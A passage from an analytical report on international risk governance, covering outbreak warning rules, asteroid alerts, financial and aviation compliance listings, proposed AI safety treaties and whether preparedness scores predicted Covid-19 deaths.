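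Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows how the text changed. If a country refuses WHO's help with an outbreak and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries, where the old text used "may". Each country must also name an authority to coordinate the work at home. The amendments add a top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

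Negotiators rejected a proposal for a lower alert level for events that need action but fall short of an emergency. This is odd because the reviews had found delays early in outbreaks, when a lower level would have been most useful. A new committee of governments will discuss how countries apply the rules, but it has no power to enforce them. Eleven governments rejected the amendments, seven of them only until their parliaments could approve them.

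The first severe test came within eight months, when WHO received an alert on 5 May 2026 about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A team investigated on 13 May, and laboratory tests two days later confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no licensed vaccine. On 16 May the director-general declared an emergency. This was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*.

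| Outbreak | Report reaches WHO | Emergency declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 11 |

By this measure the network has learned a great deal, but the epidemic still got out of control. WHO (2026) reports more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November, making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

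Much of the delay came before 5 May, while WHO had no record of the outbreak. In May, Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reported WHO's estimate that the virus had been spreading since about March. By the time Congo confirmed the disease, it had counted 246 suspected cases, five times as many as Guinea listed in its first report in 2014. The first 20 samples from one district tested negative because the local laboratory used the standard Ebola test, which detects a different species of the virus, the one involved in most of Congo's 16 earlier outbreaks. Experience had prepared Congo for its usual kind of outbreak, much as British planners had prepared for influenza.

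Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, found four earlier reports of illness in the region that looked like a viral haemorrhagic fever. Each time, investigators went out and the first tests were negative, but nobody publicly reported a cause or declared the matter resolved. The illnesses may have been unrelated, and the researchers want someone to find out. The negative tests apparently ended the investigations, although they ruled out only the diseases tested for.

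The humanitarian specialist Mukesh Kapila (2026), in *DRC’s Ebola Lessons*, also criticises the reaction to the alert. A cluster of deaths among medical staff is the classic sign of a haemorrhagic fever, because malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients, not the staff who treat them. Yet the alert "did not immediately disturb anyone's sleep" in Geneva. He thinks WHO had the signals but failed to recognise what they meant.

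Uganda did far better than Congo against the same virus. An infected man entered a private Ugandan hospital on 11 May, laboratory staff confirmed the virus on 15 May, and officials completed their first response measures the next day. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in late August, reported no new Ugandan cases since 16 July. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Uganda was dealing with a few imported cases, while armed conflict kept Congolese teams out of some affected areas. Kapila finds the evidence inconclusive on whether conflict explains most of Congo's failure, and puts more weight on clinics having lost their foreign aid. Both countries belonged to the same international network, but they differed in what their own clinics and laboratories could do, which a separate review, the Joint External Evaluation, tries to score.

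### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to fill gaps in the Regulations, especially on vaccines and medicines. It is still not in force, because countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed the deadline for the annex in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, reports that they still aim to finish it in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027.

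Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers that use them would provide part of what they make in return. The treaty sets a target of 20% of production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The idea goes back to a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu. Its health minister objected that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

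Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before getting access to the material, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Otherwise, these countries would have to share it at the start of a pandemic and hope for vaccines later. Richer countries have worried that heavy obligations would slow research or put companies off taking part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from the advocacy group Third World Network, lists even more basic points that were open in September, including what a country must do after detecting a pathogen and which laboratories and databases would take part. *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) calls control over this information the central issue in the design.

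The deadlock counts against the view that collaboration builds enough trust. Scientists from these countries have worked together on outbreaks for 25 years, but their governments still want a contract because trust between laboratories does not settle who gets the first vaccines.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid defence shows what a warning network can do when there is much less to disagree about. A telescope in Chile, part of a NASA-funded survey, discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres across and could have destroyed a city. Observatories around the world measured its position and sent the results to a clearing house in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Teams in the United States and Italy then calculated the orbit independently, so each could catch the others' mistakes.

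Two bodies set up on the recommendation of a United Nations committee deal with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and groups that calculate orbits. It issues a notice when an asteroid more than 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, starts considering a mission at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. The members agreed on these thresholds in advance so that they would not have to argue during an alert about whether the threat was serious enough to act on.

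The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025. The warning network issued its first notice on 29 January (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

This looks like a false alarm followed by a correction, but it is how a sound estimate usually behaves. Astronomers who have watched an asteroid for only a few weeks can fit many slightly different orbits to the data. The impact probability is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth. In a simplified version, the asteroid's possible positions on the critical day form a line of length *L*. If all points on the line are equally likely and Earth, with diameter *d*, lies on it, then:

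*P* ≈ *d* / *L*

Each new observation shortens the line of positions the asteroid could occupy. While the line still includes Earth, Earth takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to zero.

| Length of the line | Is Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,270,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 640,000 km | Yes | 2% |
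| 410,000 km | Yes | 3.1% |
| 200,000 km | No | 0 |

The real calculation gives more weight to the middle of the line, but the pattern is the same. If the estimates are sound, 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, and up to a third will reach 3% at some point. Officials who understand this can announce a rising figure without implying that the danger has grown.

The planning group met in Vienna in early February 2025, while the estimate was still rising. It decided to keep watching and return to the question in the spring, which was sensible with almost eight years to go. By spring, the question no longer needed discussion.

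The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day, and debris from a hit could have damaged satellites. By then it was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. A team found two short opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope, on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* (2026) reports that the new measurements cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold. The asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the team also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

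The episode tested the system's warnings but barely tested its response. NASA showed in 2022 that it could shift a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. But the planning group can only advise, and no country has a duty to launch or pay for a mission. Deflection could also divide governments in a way that observation does not. The places 2024 YR4 might have hit lay along a strip from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia, and too weak a push could have moved the impact from one country to another.

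### When someone gains by hiding the danger

*A system under stress*, a Global Challenges Foundation report by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, contrasts the 1% rule for asteroids with the lack of any similar rule for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. The report considers such a collapse far more likely than an asteroid strike. Its point about priorities is reasonable, but a threshold needs a probability estimate that everyone accepts. Physicists can calculate an asteroid's path from public data, and the asteroid does not change course in response to the forecast. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of the currents collapsing in the same way.

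Asteroids are also hard to hide. Anyone with a good telescope can check a reported sighting, and the country that reports it loses nothing. An outbreak starts inside one country's borders, and that country can suffer for reporting it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported Omicron, a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. WHO advised against border closures again in 2026, saying that they push travellers onto unmonitored routes and hurt local economies. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak has to guess whether other countries will follow that advice.

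A warning network can sometimes work despite secrecy. Seismic stations run by the nuclear test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries too. Scanning the press can also detect disease outbreaks, though less reliably. WHO picked up the news from Wuhan this way within a day, but in Congo the virus probably spread for about six weeks before WHO received an alert.

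The model is weakest for dangers that people create, since those responsible often have the means and a motive to conceal them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

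## The case that voluntary sharing is too weak

A government that hides an outbreak usually knows what it ought to do, so another country's advice would make little difference. Supporters of binding duties think the same is true of most governments that neglect extreme risks. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, explains why countries tend to spend too little on protection against global disasters. Such protection is a public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it has paid.

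Suppose stricter laboratory rules would cost a country $1 billion and prevent an average of $10 billion of harm worldwide, 3% of it inside that country. The world would gain enormously, but the country would be spending $1 billion to save itself $300 million. If *C* is the cost, *B* the worldwide benefit and *s* the country's share of it, a self-interested government acts only when:

*sB* > *C*

A network that spreads good practice can lower *C* or correct a government's underestimate of *B*, but it can't change *s*. A penalty *P* for failing to act changes the condition to *sB* + *P* > *C*, and in this example any penalty above $700 million would be enough.

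Under a voluntary arrangement, the members with the worst practices can ignore advice without penalty. They can also use the network to deflect criticism, since a minister asked about engineered pandemics can point to a yearly meeting with foreign experts. Research on emerging risks has declined among members of the OECD's risk forum, which gives this complaint some support, though the forum may not have caused the decline.

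### Treaties that would impose duties

Verdirame (2020), a professor of international law at King's College London, made the broadest proposal in the first months of Covid-19. He called for a Treaty on Risks to the Future of Humanity, backed by UN Security Council resolutions. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose free trade and international cooperation. He thought the task too political for the World Health Organization or any body of experts. One of his examples was antibiotic abuse, which breeds resistant infections that can spread anywhere, although nobody holds the countries that tolerate it to account.

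Verdirame was writing about how to hold China responsible for its part in the pandemic, but China can veto Security Council resolutions. Excluding a large economy from trade would also hurt the countries that did it, so the threat would be credible mainly against small economies. *Future Proof* adopted the idea in 2021, but Ord and two colleagues who also backed it soon suggested a gentler start. Their joint statement for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed "light structures and processes" for UN members as a possible stepping stone to a treaty.

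Governments could also promise to spend a fixed share of national income on extreme risks, a proposal from *Future Proof* that Axios reported in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021). The model was NATO members' political promise to spend 2% on defence. Three members met that target in 2014 and all were expected to by 2025, after years of American pressure and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rich countries have faced much less pressure to keep their promise to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and only four did so in 2024. Outsiders can easily check a spending target, but it does not show whether the money is well spent.

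The proposals for artificial intelligence are more detailed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a "conditional" treaty, which would halt the development of a model only if it failed a safety review. The treaty would cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the number of calculations used. A network of national AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine each model at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and safety culture, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Governments would use customs records, remote sensing and inspections to detect violations. The present AI evaluation network has no comparable power.

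The institutes would have trouble reaching a decision that everyone trusted. For security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so Chinese officials would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American company, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to recognise one another's results, and suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. They acknowledge that current tests can't certify a system as safe. An article in Time promoting the treaty gave 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000, as an example of an acceptable risk of losing control, but no existing test could show that a model meets such a limit.

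Proposals also differ on which models to cover. Among the stricter ones, Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) would place a moratorium on development above a cap, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ calculations in the draft. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched a much less strict proposal, the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, in Geneva in July 2026. Its threshold for high-risk models would be 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, up to a million times higher, according to ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch. The compact would leave national laws in place and ask governments to agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and a register of dangerous incidents. It also suggests that poorer countries use their markets and minerals as bargaining power to keep dangerous models out.

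Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They borrowed from the Financial Action Task Force and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose reviews can already cost a country money.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

The Group of Seven created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. It now also deals with the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that follow the same 40 Recommendations, none of which is legally binding. At first members relied on peer pressure and explicitly rejected blacklists, but in 2000 and 2001 they blacklisted 23 countries and territories. The present listing system began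 in 2010.

The Task Force conducts peer review through mutual evaluations, which each country has undergone roughly once a decade. A team of outside experts first compares the country's laws with the Recommendations and rates the country on each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The experts then visit to judge whether the laws work, for instance whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. The country can dispute the draft report before all the members discuss it and publish the final version.

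A country with too many failing grades automatically becomes a candidate for listing. In the early 2010s, the usual trigger was failing 10 of the 16 most important Recommendations. The country normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, it goes on the "grey list" of countries that have promised to carry out an agreed plan. It stays there until a visiting team confirms that it has carried out the plan. The worst cases go on a separate blacklist. Up to 2023, the Task Force had asked members to take full countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

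In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained how a listing can hurt a country without any formal sanction. Regulators require banks to check who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, and in 2021 they fined banks close to $2 billion for failures in money-laundering controls. The list gives banks an easy way to tell which countries are risky. Customers in listed countries face delays and higher fees, and some foreign banks stop serving them. Local banks then press their government to pass the missing laws. Morse showed that lending by foreign banks to the Philippines changed little when the country joined the grey list, but fell sharply when the Task Force threatened a worse listing.

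### What the studies found

In 2001, fewer than 10 countries had laws against financing terrorism. By Morse's count, about 20 had strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse tested whether listing had sped this up. She used a hazard model of when countries passed these laws and found that listing significantly increased the number that did.

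The timing supports her, because legislation surged just after the current list began, not after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Listed countries had more laws left to pass than others, which could exaggerate the effect. But some unlisted countries passed laws to avoid being listed, which would make the comparison understate it.

It is less clear that banks caused the change. Morse also found that foreign banks lent less to listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reran that analysis. The original model left out any country with missing economic data, which reduced 47 listed countries to 10. These models use the logarithm of lending, so a coefficient *b* means a change of *e*^*b* − 1. Converted in that way, the estimates in the published version of their study are:

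| Analysis | Data | Change in lending after listing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 656 observations | −15% | −22% to −7% |
| Fuller sample, without economic controls | 2,680 observations | −3% | −6% to +1% |
| Newer method, listings from 2010 to 2020 | Quarterly data from 2000 | −9% | −35% to +26% |

The fuller sample rules out a fall as large as Morse's, but the researchers themselves criticise the method behind that estimate. With the newer method, which avoids this problem, they find no significant effect, though a 15% fall is well within its range. They also found no reliable effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid. By contrast, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning in 2021 to compare 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP.

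Case-Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks screen customers, and learned that the Task Force's list is only one of hundreds. A standard questionnaire that large banks use has 107 questions, of which nine mention the Task Force and none mentions its lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance think governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does, and one official compared the prospect to having a gun to the head.

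This gives supporters of penalties some encouragement, since a threat can work without anyone being punished. But a threat that rests on a mistaken belief could stop working once finance ministries read the research. The evidence about laws is also much better than the evidence about crime, because nobody can measure how much dirty money moves undetected. The studies therefore can't show whether terrorists or traffickers find it harder to use banks.

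### Airlines and their governments' ratings

Civil aviation has had binding rules for much longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, sets safety standards under a 1944 treaty. A government must tell the agency if it departs from a standard, but for decades nobody systematically checked whether governments enforced the standards they had accepted.

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly, and in 1994 it began publishing the results. A country that meets the international standards is in Category 1. If it drops to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights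 under their own codes. The rating applies to the whole country, so even an excellent airline faces these restrictions if its government has too few inspectors.

The UN agency offered voluntary, confidential assessments in the mid-1990s and made audits compulsory in 1999. Auditors now ask hundreds of questions about a country's aviation laws, inspectors, licensing and surveillance, and about how it deals with known faults. The country's score is:

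effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 450 satisfactory answers out of 600 would score 75%. In 2006, national aviation chiefs agreed that countries should let the agency publish their results within two years, and that the agency would name any country that refused. If auditors find an immediate danger that a government does not promptly fix, the agency also publishes a "significant safety concern", which the press calls a red flag.

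Thailand received a red flag in June 2015, after auditors found that it had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. The UN agency removed the flag in 2017, but the country did not regain Category 1 until 2025. India recovered in a little over a year, after it hired more inspectors.

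These cases show that governments will reorganise a regulator when their airlines lose business, but they don't show how many crashes the reforms prevented, because fatal accidents are rare in any one country and aircraft were becoming safer everywhere. The penalties also benefit the country that imposes them. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but their Mexican rivals could not.

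The Financial Action Task Force has no binding rules, while the aviation treaty has had them since the 1940s. Under both, governments acted fastest when they expected to lose money. A legal duty therefore seems to matter less than whether someone checks compliance, publishes the result and can withhold something a non-compliant government wants.

### How penalties can go wrong

Critics answer that governments facing a penalty will do whatever ends it, which may not be what makes people safer. Turkey was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024. *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024), a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that Turkey met the technical requirements despite concerns about its support for Hamas. Better evidence comes from a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman, who asked banks around the world to serve fictitious and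 suspicious-looking customers. Many agreed, and mentioning the Task Force's rules in the request made no significant difference. Banks in the largest financial centres, whose governments do most to promote the rules, were among the worst at following them.

Penalties also give members a reason to conceal problems, which is why nuclear operators keep their peer reviews confidential. South Africa faced travel bans after it reported Omicron, which is unlikely to have encouraged other governments to be open. Concealment is difficult in aviation because auditors can ask to see licences and inspection records, but outsiders have no such records to check for a secret weapons laboratory.

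The burden also falls unevenly. Afronomicslaw (2024), a website on African economic law, notes that the Task Force has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, although they are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy. According to Just Security, donors such as the World Bank sometimes treat an entire grey-listed country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop payments, which can leave charities without money. At least 18 American allies have been on the list, according to Zerden (2022) in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*. But no list has yet harmed a great power much, and the great powers create much of the danger in AI and biotechnology.

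The Task Force has partly accepted this criticism. Since October 2024 it has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It usually doesn't review the poorest countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years to improve instead of one.

Binding treaties on extreme risks have a discouraging history. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Axios reported that the UN office responsible for the convention had three staff in 2021. Governments adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force because the United States, China and several other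 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues reviewed expect similar problems with binding AI agreements and recommend voluntary standards for now.

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of 224 studies of treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the main exceptions. For the rest, enforcement was the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed to help. This supports penalties, although governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

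### When networks and treaties help each other

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, made the best-known case for networks of officials in her 2004 book *A New World Order*. She argued that regulators, judges and legislators increasingly deal directly with their foreign counterparts instead of going through diplomats. They exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and bring their rules closer together. They can move faster than treaty negotiators, and because they hold power at home, they can carry out what they agree. Slaughter thought officials would also keep to good standards to protect their reputations among colleagues. Critics worry that such networks let officials make policy out of their parliaments' sight, and she wanted legislators to build stronger networks of their own.

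A good reputation among colleagues matters less to an official whose minister doesn't care about the subject. In 2002 the American international lawyer Kal Raustiala examined networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators and concluded that they often support treaties instead of replacing them. A network can fill a gap while treaty talks are stuck. It can make a later treaty easier to negotiate, because members have already adopted similar rules, and it can help weaker members build the agencies they need to comply. He also found that rules tend to travel from powerful regulators to weaker ones, so the members of a voluntary network don't necessarily have equal influence.

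Raustiala's argument fits the stepping-stone plan that Ord and his colleagues proposed. The Task Force also spent a decade developing common rules before it penalised anyone, and it could hardly have graded countries without them. But common rules don't settle disputes over who pays, as the deadlock over the Pandemic Agreement shows. A network is most likely to lead to a treaty where members want the same outcome and mainly lack skills or a common method. More meetings will not remove a member's incentive to break the rules, such as a company or country might have when racing to build advanced AI.

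### Testing penalties against a rare danger

Researchers can't wait for disasters to show whether penalties work. If each country had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of starting a catastrophic outbreak, and a penalty halved that chance, researchers would have to observe 80 penalised countries and 80 others for almost 600 years to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

Researchers could measure performance instead. If 60% of countries normally pass an unannounced outbreak drill and a penalty raises the figure to 80%, one drill in each of the same 160 countries would probably be enough to detect the increase. They can also test safeguards covertly, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman did with banks. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled them.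 Running such a test before and after a penalty took effect would reveal a change in practice that a count of new laws would miss.

Regulators could also make the comparison fairer by introducing penalties in some countries earlier than in others, in an order chosen by lot, but governments would probably object. A more practical option is to compare countries just above and just below the Task Force's $10 billion threshold. They should be similar in most respects, but only those above it face a high chance of review. If banks in the countries above the threshold became better at refusing fictitious criminals and banks in the countries below it did not, that would be good evidence that the threat changes behaviour. There may be too few countries near the threshold for a firm answer. Researchers would also need to check whether the countries above it had begun to report fewer of their own failures,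 because a penalty that improved banks but discouraged regulators from reporting problems could do more harm than good in a network meant to give early warning.

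## Whether preparedness scores and expert forecasts predict what happens

A network can spread good practice only if someone can tell, before a disaster, which practices are good. All five models depend on experts being able to do this, and most also depend on experts being able to foresee new dangers. Covid-19 tested whether experts can judge preparedness, because health experts had already scored nearly every country when the virus appeared. A 2022 forecasting tournament has begun to test whether experts can foresee new dangers.

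### How health experts score a country

WHO and its partners launched the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic. It is a voluntary peer review of how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Its first version covered 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance, immunisation, food safety and radiation accidents.

Officials from several ministries first assess their own country, scoring each of 48 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (a capacity the country can sustain). A team of outside experts then visits for about a week, questions the officials, inspects sites such as laboratories and emergency centres, and settles the final scores in discussion with the hosts. WHO publishes the report, which also lists priorities for improvement. More than 100 countries had completed an evaluation by early 2020.

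Nuclear operators keep their peer reviews secret to encourage candour, but a health ministry knows that donors and journalists will read its evaluation. The ministry may want a high score to look competent or a low one to attract aid, and the visiting evaluators need its agreement on the score.

The Global Health Security Index is based on public sources, so it does not need governments to cooperate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed it with the research company Economist Impact and published the first edition in October 2019. According to *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021), analysts answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries and combine the answers into 34 indicators, six categories and an overall score out of 100.

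| | Joint External Evaluation | Global Health Security Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The government, then an outside team | Analysts at Economist Impact |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and site visits | Public documents and data |
| Countries | Those that volunteer | 195 |
| Coverage in the first version | 19 areas, mostly technical | Six categories, including political and social conditions |

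A desk study can cover every country, but its scores depend on what governments publish. A ministry with a well-written plan that nobody has practised can outscore one whose staff are experienced but whose procedures are not online.

The first edition of the Global Health Security Index concluded that no country was fully prepared, but its ranking attracted more attention. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. On 26 February 2020, President Donald Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready. More than 1.1 million Americans have since died of Covid-19.

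### Scores against Covid-19 deaths

Early studies found that countries with higher scores on either system did not fare better in the pandemic. In 2020 Haider and colleagues found that neither score was correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. Aitken and colleagues reported that year that the index did predict the burden of Covid-19, "but in the opposite direction", with high-scoring countries doing worse. Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well OECD members responded. The independent panel chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded that preparedness measurement needed a fundamental reassessment.

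Part of the reversed result came from undercounted deaths. A country with good laboratories and death records counts more of its dead, so it looks worse than a country that misses most of them. Post-mortem research in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official count. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

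Thomas Bollyky and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 Lancet study that covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated total infections, including undiagnosed ones, and adjusted fatality rates for age. Neither preparedness score had a meaningful link with either measure, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had lower infection rates. If higher trust caused the lower rates, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people about 40%.

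Trust itself plausibly helped, since people who trust official advice are more likely to follow it. But trusting societies also tend to have less corruption and inequality, so the effect of trust is hard to isolate. Most of the variation in infection rates between countries remained unexplained.

In a reanalysis a year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, reached a more favourable result for the index. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, because this measure depends less on a country's ability to diagnose Covid-19. They then compared each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate:

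ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ *uᵢpᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the American death rate in age group *i*, and *pᵢ* is the number of people in that group in the country. Suppose two countries have the same number of people, but one has a much older population.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ratio | 0.6 | 1.5 |

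The younger country's crude toll is half the older country's, but it lost 50% more people than expected for its age structure, while the older country lost 40% fewer than expected. Using another country's death rates as the reference barely changed the ranking.

Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and the crude excess death rate was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the age adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Allowing for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% range 0.06 to 0.37). The average person lived in a country with a ratio of 1.79. If the link were causal and constant, raising such a country's score by 20 points would nearly halve its death toll.

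The result depends heavily on which estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they substituted estimates from WHO or The Economist, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. Many low-scoring countries do not record most deaths, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. For those countries, IHME's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models relied too much on reported deaths, but IHME's model could instead have overestimated deaths in poorly prepared countries. Nobody can settle the matter without better death records.

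The researchers also had a stake in the result. Three of the eight worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two at Brown University's School of Public Health, which by then was helping to produce the index. They declared no competing interests. They published the unfavourable results with the other death estimates, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but independent researchers should repeat the analysis.

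### Effective government, and the American exception

The risk environment category, which covers factors such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, was the most closely linked to lower mortality. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, and it was the only category whose link held with all three sets of death estimates. Unlike the training of laboratory staff, the effectiveness of the rest of government is largely outside a health ministry's control.

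Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately and adjusted only for income, so their results cannot show whether laboratories and response plans still matter once a country has an effective government. Countries with good laboratories may simply have governments that do most things well.

The United States had the highest overall score but only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. It ranked 30th of the 57 for risk environment. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest ratios, and all were in the top 20 for risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the poor American result partly to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing and confusing public messages.

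Among the measures an international network might recommend, agreements with neighbouring countries on handling health emergencies were associated with lower mortality, even after adjustment for income. Practising response plans had no clear association with mortality, and neither did completing a Joint External Evaluation or the equivalent review of veterinary services. Rose and colleagues, who used excess deaths without the age-adjusted ratio, found that countries with completed evaluations did better during the first 100 days but little better after that. Governments get the same credit whether they run exercises well or badly, so these results are a poor guide to what good exercises can achieve.

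Ledesma and colleagues also did not find the protective effect of trust that the Lancet study reported. However, they measured a narrower kind of trust, in medical and health advice, and compared it with deaths instead of infections. Public confidence in government, which is closer to the Lancet measure, was associated with lower mortality.

### What the scores can be used for

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that critics have judged the scores by the wrong standard. Governments and donors use them to find gaps, such as a shortage of epidemiologists, and to decide where to spend money. A capacity can be necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders may fail to use it. Rose and colleagues compare the index to an inspection of a building's fire alarms, which cannot show whether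 people will leave when the alarms sound.

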